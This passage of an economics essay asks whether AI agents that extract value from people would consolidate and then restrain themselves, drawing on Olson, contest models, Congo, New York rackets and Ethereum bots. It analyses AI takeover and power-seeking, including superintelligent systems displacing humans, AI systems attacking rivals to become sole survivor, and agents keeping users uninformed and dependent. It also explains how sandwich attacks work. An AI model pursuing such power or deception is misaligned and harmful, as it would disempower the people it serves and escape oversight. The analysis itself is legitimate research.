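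People could also lose out while they are still productive. Imagine that the people on a plot of land make 10 each period and need 6 to live. An extractor can take at most 4 without starving them. If machines on the same plot would bring in 30 after running costs, the extractor gives up 26 each period by letting the people stay. Producing more than they consume doesn't protect the people, because they occupy land the extractor could use more profitably.

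In this situation, the long horizon that would protect the victims from a grab makes it worthwhile to replace them with machines. Suppose it costs 100 to clear the plot and install the machines. For an extractor with a discount factor of 0.5, the people are worth 8 in total and the machines 60, which is less than the cost of installing them, so it leaves the people alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the people are worth 40 and the machines 300, or 200 after the installation cost, so it removes the people.

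In a historical parallel, Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to conquer another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. He cited a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves are almost entirely absent from the simplest societies but common in more advanced agricultural ones. So a stationary bandit needs subjects who produce a surplus. If a weaker group produces none, a stronger group has no reason to rule it. The stronger group may leave the weaker one alone, but if it wants their hunting grounds, it has no economic reason to let them stay.

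Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose this competition without any theft. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew richer. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, imagined a small group of people living in luxury on an acre of land, while others came to see this as a selfish waste because the same land and energy could run perhaps millions of artificial minds.

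Duvenaud did not consider this outcome certain. He said that keeping humans alive would be very cheap and that they might plausibly receive a small income forever. Whether the low cost helps depends on what the controller wants. A controller that cares only about its total take will compare 4 with 30 on every plot, no matter how many other plots it has. One that cares even a little about people, and controls an economy thousands of times larger than today's, could keep them all in comfort for a tiny share of its output.

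Thompson replies that if an ASI needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting, they could pay it to stop. The more serious the harm, the more effort they would put into finding a way to pay. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that those who cause harm and those who suffer it can bargain over it. But an ASI with no use for anything people own has no reason to accept their payment. Even if it does want something they have, they may not have enough to offer. The people on the plot can pay at most 4 per period, and the ASI would want at least 30 to give up its machines. They value their lives at far more than 30 but cannot pay that much. Paying the ASI could work when the harm is cheap to avoid, for example by moving a polluting factory a few miles, as long as the ASI cannot simply take the money.

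### States that do not need their citizens

The same question arises for a human government that controls AI agents or gets its revenue from the companies that run them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour income has made up about 60 percent of US national output for more than a century. A government funded by taxes on this income has an interest in educating people and keeping them healthy. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse orders, and has to avoid provoking the part of the population they come from.

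If AI does most of the work, revenue from taxing labour shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. A government cannot collect more from workers than they earn, so if labour receives 5 percent of national income, even a 100 percent tax could not raise more than that 5 percent. The state would have to tax consumption instead, and eventually the machines. Its encompassing interest would then be in data centres and power stations, and in citizens only to the extent that running the machines still required them.

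Oil-dependent countries provide a partial test. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

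Both rulers were stationary bandits by Olson's definition, with a monopoly and a long time in office, but their encompassing interest was mainly in oil and gas. Under Olson's theory, neither therefore had much reason to invest in ordinary people, and the theory cannot explain why one did. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who live off oil want above all to stay in power, and build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The Intelligence Curse casts doubt on whether such threats would work against a state with advanced AI, which could detect unrest early and use autonomous weapons against it. Kulveit and colleagues share this worry.

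Norway shows that a government can keep serving people even when it has a large income that does not depend on their work. About 30 percent of its state revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its citizens already controlled the government when the money arrived, so the government did not need an economic reason to share it.

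Korinek and Lockwood consider a future in which such control survives and advanced AI systems hold most of the capital. Much like Clark's fishery owner, society must then decide how much of the machines' capital to take each year for human benefit and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4 percent. The more patient people are, the less they would take from the machines each year. This arrangement reverses Thompson's case and requires people to remain strong enough to collect the tax.

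### What AI agents need from people in late 2026

In late 2026, AI agents are far from self-sufficient. They do a large and growing share of the work done on computers, but people still build the data centres, run the chip factories, repair the power lines and mine the metals. An agent usually runs on hardware owned by a company, which pays for it with money from customers and investors. The agent stops if the company stops paying or switches it off.

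Today's agents are therefore closest to the first of Thompson's four cases, in which people can still punish theft. A bank can freeze an account, an exchange can ban a bot, and a court can fine the company behind it. These measures work only if someone detects the extraction and can trace it to an operator within reach, which is often difficult.

Agents also still depend on human output. A trading bot has no orders to exploit if customers stop trading, and a crawler has little new to copy if people stop writing. So the possibility that machines would make better use of the land gives no one a reason to stop limiting what they take today. Data centres and households already compete for electricity, which is an early and much milder version of the same conflict.

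An agent can depend on people in general without having an encompassing interest in the people it takes from. An agent that empties pensioners' bank accounts needs engineers to keep its servers running, but it does not need those pensioners again, and its operator would lose almost nothing if they never recovered. A company that earns fees from an exchange and a gang that runs fraudulent agents from abroad both rely on human labour for their electricity, but the company has an encompassing interest in its customers, while the gang generally has none in its victims.

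### Rulers who want something other than revenue

Olson assumes that a stationary bandit behaves much like a firm that maximises profit. The economist Tyler Cowen questioned this in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). He suggested that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or "something even more idiosyncratic". If so, they had no particular reason to stop at the tax rate that brought in the most revenue, or to avoid policies that ruined their subjects.

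However, the armies and prestige that Olson's autocrats wanted are expensive, so a ruler who pursues power also needs revenue. Thompson likewise argues that an ASI with a strange goal will still look for the most efficient way to get resources, because resources help with nearly any goal.

Olson thought that Stalinist regimes had taken a larger share of output for their own purposes than any earlier regime, so they do not seem to have been indifferent to revenue. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* summarises his explanation. Stalin took over land and nearly all capital and kept basic wages low, so people were poor and had to work more. But he let them keep most of what they earned from additional work, so they still had an incentive to do it.

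The straight-line example shows why this method is so effective. Suppose the sole extractor demands a fixed payment of 50 units and lets people keep everything beyond that, instead of taking 50 percent and getting 25 units. People then have a reason to produce all 100 units. The extractor receives 50, twice as much as before, and the 50 that people keep only just compensates them for the work. The extractor still takes half of output, but people are worse off than under the flat rate because they have lost all the gain from their work.

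An AI agent that knew each user's income and habits could charge in a similar way, with a high fixed fee and a low price for additional use. Its interest in output would give it a reason to keep people working, but not to leave them much. Olson thought Stalin's system also depended unusually heavily on its managers, a weakness that took decades to appear and eventually destroyed it.

None of this answers Cowen's example of Mao, whose Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of the people he ruled. Cowen's second point applies even to a ruler who wants only revenue. A stationary bandit has a lot to lose, so he may oppose reforms that would enrich his subjects, for fear that a wealthier and freer society would overthrow him.

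This fear can outweigh Olson's incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler can collect 45 a year from prosperous subjects but has a 20 percent chance of losing power each year. If he keeps them poor, he collects only 30, but the chance falls to 5 percent. Leaving aside any other discounting, prosperity is worth 45/0.2, or 225, to him, and poverty is worth 30/0.05, or 600. He keeps his subjects poor because he is patient and wants to go on taxing them. Olson would probably have replied that subjects seldom overthrow rulers, because large groups rarely act together. He thought that most autocrats fell for other reasons, such as succession crises. Cowen's argument still works if rich subjects are dangerous in other ways, for example because they can pay a rival army.

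The danger to an AI agent that extracts from its users is often that they will discover what it takes, move to a competitor or get it shut down. An agent that wants to keep its position could therefore gain by making its users less informed and more dependent on it, even if they then earn less and pay it less.

Thompson's reply about strange goals is convincing for an ASI that always wants more paperclips, since more zinc next year means more paperclips, but it is weaker for other kinds of goals. An agent told to earn a million dollars by Friday gains nothing from output on Saturday. An agent tasked with holding a larger share of a market than any rival may accept a smaller market in order to dominate it. If an agent's goal is to prevent anyone from interfering with it, productive and well-organised people are a threat as well as a source of income.

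## When one extractor displaces its rivals

A sole extractor may have good reasons for restraint, but it first has to displace its rivals. In Olson's explanation, a bandit leader takes this step because ruling a domain earns him "more in tax theft than he could have obtained from migratory plunder". But White Wolf would also have earned more with a monopoly, so a larger prize gives every rival more reason to fight.

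### What a rival gains by fighting

In the straight-line example, two extractors that share a domain get 11.1 units each per period, and a sole extractor gets 25. Either extractor would gain 13.9 units per period by driving the other out and lose 11.1 if driven out itself. So both have reason to arm themselves, and nothing in Olson's model makes one stronger than the other.

An extractor gains much less from removing one rival when it has many. One of ten extractors gets about 0.83 units. If it eliminates a rival, its take rises to 1 unit, a gain of 0.17, and the eight other survivors gain the same amount without fighting. The attacker bears the whole burden of the fight but receives only a ninth of the benefit. Olson used this reasoning to explain why a large population fails to keep the peace, and it applies equally well to a large population of bandits.

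Extractors gain more from displacing a rival when fewer rivals remain. When three extractors become two, each survivor's take rises from 6.25 to 11.1 units, and when two become one, the survivor's take more than doubles. Many small extractors could therefore coexist for a long time, while two or three large ones are more likely to fight until one is left.

Restraint is a handicap during such a fight if the extractors use what they take to fight. Suppose one of two extractors lowers its share from a third to a quarter, as it might if it already thought like an owner. Output rises to 41.7 units, of which the restrained extractor gets 10.4 and its rival 13.9. The rival now has a third more to spend on fighting than the restrained extractor does. People may therefore suffer most while extractors are competing for control, and by the end people may produce so little that the winner gains nothing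 by sparing them, as with the overfished stock.

### How much an advantage is worth

Economists model these struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its share of the prize. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the usual version, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined its properties. If one side puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first side's share is

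xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

Effort could mean soldiers, legal fees or computing power. The exponent m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in effort turns into a larger share of the winnings. A side with twice its rival's effort wins 59 percent if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 89 percent if m is 3. As m increases without limit, the share won by the side with more effort approaches 100 percent, however small its lead.

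Hirshleifer notes that the result can be either a share of the prize or a probability of winning all of it. This difference matters a lot for the consolidation claim. If one side gets 67 percent of a domain, its rival still holds 33 percent. If it instead has a 67 percent chance of getting the whole domain, only one side will remain after the fight, and low decisiveness just makes it harder to predict which.

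If the sides divide the prize, the outcome depends on how their shares change over repeated rounds. Suppose each side spends the same fraction of its winnings on fighting in the next round, and one side starts with twice the other's effort. The stronger side's share then changes as follows.

| Decisiveness (m) | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
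| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

A side that puts in twice its rival's effort wins less than twice the rival's share when m is 0.5, so the weaker side catches up. When m is 3, the stronger side wins eight times the rival's share, and the weaker side can barely fight in the second round.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which each contestant divides its effort between production and fighting. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above what contestants need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to a formless condition he calls amorphy.

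In amorphy, contestants use up resources on the move and do not try to hold them. Hirshleifer gives the example of fish in the open sea, which do not defend territories because their food does not stay in one place. Olson's roving bandits behave similarly, and may have no choice if they cannot keep others away from what they live on. Swindlers who contact strangers online are in this position because none of them can reserve a victim. A swindler who spares someone's savings therefore mostly benefits the next swindler.

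Hirshleifer's income condition would also limit the number of extractors. If each extractor in the straight-line example needs 5 units a period to keep running, three can survive on 6.25 each, but a fourth would reduce each one's income to 4. The number would fall to one only if the running cost were above 11.1. An AI agent has to pay for computing, but if computing costs little compared with what the agent extracts, running costs will not produce a monopoly.

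A settled extractor may also be hard to dislodge. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) describe a version of the formula that favours the defender. If the defender would win 80 percent of the time against an attacker that makes equal effort, an attacker that makes twice the effort wins only 33 percent of the time when m is 1. This advantage protects an established monopolist, but it also protects several extractors that are each established in a different place.

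### Patience and the decision to fight

Olson's theory relies on patience to restrain a sole extractor, but patience can make fighting more likely while rivals remain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a fight can change the balance between rivals far into the future, whereas short-term settlements leave it unchanged. A rival that cares about the future may therefore fight even when settling would be better in the short term.

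In the straight-line example, if two equal extractors fight until one is left, each has a 50 percent chance of getting 25 units a period, or 12.5 on average. Sharing brings each of them 11.1, so fighting gains each an average of 1.4 units a period. If fighting has a one-time cost of 5 units for each, the choice depends on how much they value future periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gain is worth 2.8 in total and both do better to share. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 13.9 and both do better to fight.

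Hirshleifer pointed out in a 1989 article that under the ratio formula, two rivals can never remain at peace, because if neither spends anything on fighting, the smallest effort by one of them wins everything. Yet rivals do sometimes leave each other alone, so he proposed a second formula, based on the difference between the two efforts, under which a side that spends nothing still keeps something. He thought the ratio formula would suit an open battlefield where everyone is well informed, and the difference formula would suit places with refuges, poor information, and winners who get tired or distracted.

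In his example of the second formula, neither side gains by starting a fight over a prize worth 100, because the first unit put into fighting yields exactly one unit. If the prize were worth 200, the first unit would yield two, and peace would break down. A more valuable monopoly, which leads to order in Olson's story, can therefore cause fighting.

A monopoly can also arise without much of a fight. In an example from Hirshleifer, the prize is worth 400 to one side and only 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on fighting and the second spends nothing, since it does better by accepting the 7 percent it can keep without resisting. Unequal patience could produce the same four-to-one ratio. A steady income of 25 units is worth 250 to an extractor with a discount factor of 0.9, but 62.5 to one with a discount factor of 0.6. If the impatient rival gives up, control passes to the extractor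 with more reason to limit its extraction afterwards. This is probably the best argument for linking consolidation to moderation, but it requires rivals that differ a lot in patience, since two equally patient ones might fight to the end.

### An AI system with a head start

A contest function compares what two sides can do at the same moment, but an AI system that develops first might attack before its rivals are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this possibility in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. They assume that AI systems seek power and define an attack as an action that permanently disables a rival that has not yet completed its defence.

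In the simplest version there are two systems. Each goes through a takeoff, the period from its creation to the point where it is free to pursue its goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The second begins its takeoff later, and the delay is the lag. The leader can attack once its takeoff and its attack preparations are complete. The follower is safe once the lag, its own takeoff and its defence preparations are over. Since takeoff takes both systems equally long, it cancels out, and the leader wins if

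attack time < lag + defence time.

For example, if an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 6, a leader that is 5 days ahead wins because its attack is ready one day before the follower's defence. If the leader is only 3 days ahead, the follower completes its defence on the ninth day and survives.

Because of this cancellation, a faster takeoff does not by itself make a single winner more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the shape of a takeoff matters, because when progress speeds up, a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different answer because success in their basic model depends only on who finishes first. They suggest that in later models, success could also depend on relative ability.

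Nobody knows how long any of these stages will take, but the model can be used to turn beliefs about them into probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days. This person thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the lag is longest and a 2 percent chance that the defence time is. The probability of a single survivor is then at least 92 percent. In the remaining 8 percent of cases, the attack takes longest and the outcome depends on the exact times.

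They also work through two cases in which the times vary randomly around averages. In the first, the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, and a single survivor is almost certain. In the second, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, and the probability of a single survivor is about 0.3 percent, because the follower completes its defence on average 12 time units before the attack is ready. If the average lag in the second case were 27, the probability would be 50 percent, and at 39 it would be above 99 percent. A forecaster would therefore need to know the lag quite precisely to use this model. The figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of what will happen.

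Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless argue provisionally that defending could well take longer than attacking. In computer security, attackers need to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side has time to find one weakness out of a hundred, they will rarely find the same one. The advantage may shift if both sides invest heavily, because a defender that repairs nearly every weakness leaves the attacker little to use.

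The leader must also prefer attacking to leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack if it has more than a 50 percent chance of success. If retaliation or the loss of trade reduces the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader needs more than an 80 percent chance.

### Many rivals and uncertain leaders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why several AI systems are more likely to survive when there are more of them to begin with. An attacker trying to become the sole survivor must defeat each rival before that rival completes its defence, and dividing its resources among many targets slows each attack. Each system also faces more potential attackers, which makes defence more attractive.

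Having more rivals can greatly reduce a leader's chance of defeating them all. If a leader has a 92 percent chance of defeating each rival and the outcomes are independent, it has a 66 percent chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 43 percent chance of defeating all ten of ten. But the outcomes may not be independent, because rivals that run the same software have the same weaknesses, and an attack that works on one may work on all.

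Uncertainty about who is ahead also encourages defence. A system that may be behind is less confident that its attack will succeed and has more reason to fear being attacked first. Since being disabled is the worst outcome, it does better to protect itself. Political scientists usually expect uncertainty to make fighting more likely, because rivals with good information about each other's strength can agree on a settlement that reflects it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems cannot reach such settlements, since the leader would still gain by attacking after the follower had made concessions. If rival systems could make binding agreements, secrecy about who leads might do more harm than good.

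They tentatively consider several survivors safer for people than one, because some of the survivors might be on people's side. If none are, and they all extract from the same people, Olson's arithmetic is a reason to doubt this. In the straight-line example, five such survivors would together take 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for one.

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) reaches a very different conclusion about large numbers. In its model, competition pushes small societies towards equality, but in sufficiently large ones power always ends up with a few people. People build up power to improve their chances of winning conflicts over resources, and it wears away unless they renew it. Building power faster is disproportionately harder. In the long run, everyone may share power equally, a few may share it, or one may hold it all.

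Hirshleifer's difference formula, which Papazyan uses, helps explain this reversal. Under the formula, an extra unit of power raises a rival's chance of winning most when that chance is near 50 percent. If two rivals have chances of 60 and 40 percent, an extra unit adds the same amount for either, so the weaker one has as much reason to invest as the stronger. Suppose instead that one of ten rivals has a 30 percent chance and the other nine have about 8 percent each. An extra unit then adds roughly three times as much to the leader's chance as to anyone else's. The leader invests more, and the others become discouraged and fall further behind.

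The two models differ mainly in how long protection lasts. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a completed defence stops all later attacks from anyone, so a system that survives the first encounter is safe. In Papazyan's, those who stop investing lose their power. Software defences need constant repair as attackers find new weaknesses, so Papazyan's assumption seems more realistic for AI agents over long periods. But Papazyan's model also allows power to settle with a few extractors instead of one, and three extractors that shared a domain would still take 75 percent.

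### Coalitions against the strongest

An extractor that could defeat any one of its rivals may still lose if they unite. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that coalition politics happens in the big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody".

In the contest formula, m measures how decisive differences in effort are. When m is 3, a leader that puts in twice as much effort as each of nine rivals wins 47 percent if all ten fight separately, but about 1 percent if the nine combine their efforts. When m is 1, the leader wins 18 percent in both cases. High decisiveness therefore helps a leader against divided rivals but leaves it almost no chance against a united opposition.

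Millidge also compares this to frequency-dependent selection in evolution. When a species becomes very successful, other species gain more by specialising in ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks without any agreement among them. Similarly, if one trading strategy came to dominate an exchange, other traders would earn more by designing bots to exploit its patterns. In a later essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) adds that returns to intelligence may diminish and that physical limits slow the expansion of hardware. Both would make it harder for one AI system to pull far ahead.

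Olson's work on collective action suggests that a coalition against the leading extractor is hard to assemble, because rivals that stay out of the fight also benefit if the leader loses. Three rivals could probably agree to resist more easily than three hundred. Adding rivals increases the opposition's combined strength but makes it harder to organise, unless easy communication or copying lets software agents overcome this problem.

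The coalition also has to decide what to do after winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe models in which groups fight for a prize and the members of the winning group then fight over how to divide it. A single group of everyone would waste the least on conflict if members could commit to a division in advance, but it is generally not the most efficient arrangement if they cannot and managing conflict inside the group uses up resources. So an alliance that brings down a leader may then break up and leave several extractors. If it stays together and sets one limit on what its members take, it becomes the new dominant controller.

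### Divided domains and mixed ones

Olson discussed the failure of consolidation elsewhere in his argument, when he explained how democracies arise without outside help. His explanation was that no leader was strong enough to defeat the others. In that situation, he expected one of two outcomes, depending on how the rival groups are spread across the territory.

If each group occupies its own area, its leader can become an autocrat there, resulting in a set of small autocracies. Leaders can't rule their followers separately if the groups live mixed together, or if small domains would not be viable, for instance because neighbours would attack them. The leaders can then keep fighting without result or agree to share power.

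Olson's example is England after its seventeenth-century civil wars. The main Protestant groups were fairly evenly matched, and none could impose its will on the rest. In 1689 their leaders accepted a Parliament that included them all, and they protected themselves from each other with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights. At first only a small part of the population could vote.

Online platforms look more like the separate areas. An exchange or a social network has a clear border because people must log in and the owner can exclude a program. Each platform's owner could become a small autocrat even if no one controls the whole internet. As with two extractors that each control half the people, this would be enough to moderate extraction, provided that people on one platform do not also pay extractors elsewhere.

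But the same people use many platforms. One person may have accounts with a bank, a shop, an employer and several social networks, and an agent on any of them can take money that the others also want. A password can protect an account but not its owner's income or attention. Users therefore resemble Olson's mixed population more than their accounts do. A bank that protected its customers' savings perfectly would still lose business if other companies' agents had persuaded those customers to spend everything.

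Olson's reasoning suggests that users would face either endless rivalry among extractors or an agreement to share power. The companies that run the agents might, for example, accept common limits on hidden commissions, enforced by a body that none of them controls. If they kept to a combined limit of 50 percent, users would be as well off as under one extractor, even though extraction had not consolidated. But England's leaders made their agreement to protect themselves from each other, and companies could just as easily agree to leave users with less. Such an agreement is also easier for a few large companies to reach than for thousands of anonymous operators.

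### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) provides unusually direct evidence on when bandits settle. The Congolese government had lost direct control of large parts of eastern Congo, where many armed groups and members of the army ran illegal businesses. Sánchez de la Sierra assembled a yearly record, going back to 1995, of what armed actors did in 650 locations, and examined how they responded when local minerals became more valuable. Congo produces too little of these minerals to set their world price, so he could treat the price changes as independent of local conditions.

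In 2000, the coming release of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off speculation in coltan, a mineral used in the console. The price rose from $90 a kilogram to a peak of $590, then collapsed by the end of the year. Armed groups responded to the rise by establishing monopolies of violence at the mines, where they protected the miners and taxed outgoing coltan, which is bulky and difficult to hide. This happened mainly at mines near airports, where traders could ship the coltan out.

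Gold became much more expensive in the following years, especially after 2006, but miners can easily conceal the small amounts they find. This time armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed individuals and food sales, and built an administration to collect the money.

This supports Olson's view that a richer domain attracts bandits who stay. It also adds a condition, because the armed groups settled where they could see what people earned or spent. By analogy, a company that runs an exchange can observe every order and charge for it, as the groups did with coltan. An agent that wins users' trust in private conversations takes value that outsiders can hardly see. Anyone who wanted to monopolise this would need to control something else, such as the accounts through which users pay.

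The monopolies were local, however. Sánchez de la Sierra describes one armed group, the NDC-R, that had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017. It controlled 108 villages, taxed 38,480 adults and had its own courts, logo and anthem. It taxed business turnover at 10 percent, a rate that could compete with the government's. Hundreds of other armed units operated in the region during the study period. After more than two decades, eastern Congo looked far more like Olson's set of small autocracies than like a territory under one ruler.

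Higher prices may also bring more fighting. CDEP's *Bandits or States?*, an outline of the research project, predicts that places with more revenue to seize will have both more monopolies of violence and more battles to control them. A study of where monopolies appear can confirm the first prediction, but that would not by itself show that the number of rivals is falling overall.

Using household assets, weddings and migration as signs of welfare, Sánchez de la Sierra found that local people gained from a stationary bandit if it was a popular militia or the Congolese army, but not if it was an armed group from outside. He attributes this to the groups' aims, since militias and the army had some concern for the population. Olson would have expected a secure monopolist to help its subjects whatever its aims. Outside groups may have expected to leave sooner, but the result is still a reason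 not to assume that every local monopoly is an improvement.

Removing one extractor does not necessarily leave fewer extractors. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *On the Ends of the State*, compared two ways in which the Congolese state dealt with rebels. When a military operation stopped rebels from taxing people, the rebels plundered them instead. When the state negotiated, the rebels did not turn to plunder, but new rebel groups were encouraged to form. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack permanently disables a rival and nobody replaces it. AI agents could be much easier to replace than rebels, since anyone with the software, a computer and a little money can start another one.

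### Illegal markets in New York

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that New York's bookmaking, loan-sharking and numbers game (an illegal lottery) had many separate operators, and he saw little sign that anyone controlled these markets. He used seized records and interviews with police and informants to test the popular belief that the Mafia used violence to monopolise illegal markets in American cities.

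He attributed this mainly to the businesses being illegal. An operator could not enforce a contract in court or easily borrow from a bank, and the police could seize what he owned. Every additional employee might inform on him. These dangers kept firms small and made it hard to build an organisation that could watch a whole city. A monopoly might have been very profitable, but it would have cost too much to acquire and police.

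This is a problem for Olson's example of a Mafia family that controls all crime in its neighbourhood and therefore protects the people who live there. Reuter found that the Mafia's role was mostly to settle disputes between criminals who could not sue each other. A reputation for violence was valuable in this business, and one organisation could settle disputes for many independent operators.

*Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) recounts the philosopher Robert Nozick's prediction of such a monopoly. He argued that if competing firms sold protection, one would eventually dominate and become a minimal state. The economist David Friedman thought several protection firms could coexist because settling disputes by bargaining would save them money compared with fighting. Reuter's findings suggest that even if Nozick is right about protection, the customers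 of a dominant protector may continue to compete. The protector would moderate their extraction only if it limited what they took from their victims, rather than just stopping them from fighting each other.

Reuter's explanation suggests that consolidation among AI agents is more likely where extraction is legal. A company that takes hidden commissions within the law can raise money, sign contracts, buy its competitors and sue people who copy its software. A gang that runs fraudulent agents can do few of these things openly. Software can replace employees who might talk to the police, but the gang still has to hide its servers and money. Fraud may therefore remain divided among many small operators, who have the least reason to care what happens to the people they rob.

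## Evidence from trading bots, web crawlers and language-model agents

Reuter had to reconstruct New York's rackets from seized records and informants. Trading bots leave a much better record, because public blockchains store every transaction they make. Web crawlers leave traces in the logs of the sites they visit. Researchers can also rerun experiments on language-model agents under different rules.

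### Trading bots on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. Anyone can see the trades waiting in its public queue. Many of these trades go to exchanges that are programs, which hold a pool of two assets and raise the price of whichever one people buy.

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and the exchange keeps the product of these two numbers constant. Ignoring fees, a user who spends $1,000 gets 9.09 tokens. If a bot spends $1,000 just before the user does, the bot gets the 9.09 tokens and the user gets 7.58, which is 17 percent fewer. The bot then sells its tokens back to the pool for $1,180, gaining $180. Traders call this a sandwich attack because the bot's two trades surround the user's.

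Most of these bots are simple programs, so they show what operators do for profit but not how an AI agent would reason about restraint.

Users can set the worst price they will accept, and the trade fails if the price goes beyond it. Once one bot has pushed the price to that limit, nothing is left for a second. Additional bots therefore do not increase the total taken from each trade, unlike in the n-extractor example. They compete for it by paying for an earlier place in the block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) describes the resulting bidding wars on Ethereum, in which bots kept raising the fees they offered to get ahead of each other.

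Open bidding continues on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, studied 3,032 addresses that trading bots use there, although one operator may have many addresses. In July 2025 Base replaced each two-second auction with ten auctions of 0.2 seconds each. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that this cut the fees bots paid for priority by 59 percent. They argue that ordinary users bear these fees through worse prices. If so, the new rules may have helped users without any consolidation among the bots, though operators could have kept some of the savings.

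On Ethereum itself, bots now rely on a few firms to get their trades recorded. Since a redesign in September 2022, bots have mostly sent their trades to builders, which assemble whole blocks and bid to have them added to the record. The many computers that maintain the record, called validators, take turns choosing a block and normally accept the highest bid. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) that no builder had more than 20 percent of the market in late 2022. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7 percent between them.

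Beaverbuild has since moved to BuilderNet, a network in which builders share transactions. In a sample of about one day's blocks, Titan built 51 percent, BuilderNet 30 percent and Quasar, a newer builder, 15.5 percent, according to Rated's market tracker, *PBS Landscape*. Titan's share of the profits is probably larger. Greenfield Capital, an investor in Titan's parent company, estimates it at 80 to 85 percent of what builders earn after paying validators. Block building is also concentrated on Binance's blockchain, where two builders produce more than 87 percent of blocks and one of them takes about three quarters of the net profit, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

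An auction for whole blocks has very high decisiveness, since a slightly higher bid wins everything. Suppose the transactions in the public queue are worth 10 units to any builder, and one builder also has a private deal with a bot worth another 2. That builder can win by bidding just over 10 and keep almost 2. Bots then prefer to deal with that builder, because their trades go through only in the winning block. Zhang and colleagues found 75 such exclusive or nearly exclusive sources of trades, which provided about 71 percent of builders' trading-related revenue between September 2023 and August 2025.

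Exclusive deals helped the leading builders get ahead, but their market shares later stopped correlating with income from those deals. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the design of the auction, which rewards size, gives builders unequal information and makes entry difficult. This is fairly strong support for the consolidation claim, but control went to firms that sell places in the block rather than to a winning bot, and consolidation has so far stopped at two or three firms.

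Bot activity has also become concentrated. The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* links one bot to roughly 70 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum. Despite its dominance, the bot was unsophisticated enough that an attacker took $7.5 million from it by feeding it 66 fake tokens over several weeks.

Consolidation does not seem to have produced restraint. Cointelegraph Research estimates that sandwich attacks cost traders about $60 million a year, based on data from November 2024 to October 2025. The attackers' profit margin was only about 5 percent because most of the money went to builders in fees. Competition among bots has therefore changed who gets the money much more than how much users lose.

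Sandwich extraction did slow during this period, but probably for other reasons. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* attributes a fall in the value validators capture to improvements in the network. It also mentions efforts to get users to send trades privately, where bots cannot see them, and the growth of competing networks. If this is right, extraction fell because users hid their trades or moved to other networks.

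Titan assembles half of all blocks but is not a dominant controller, because it could not easily limit the bots' extraction. If it refused to include sandwich attacks, bots would send them to BuilderNet, which could then afford higher bids and would win more blocks.

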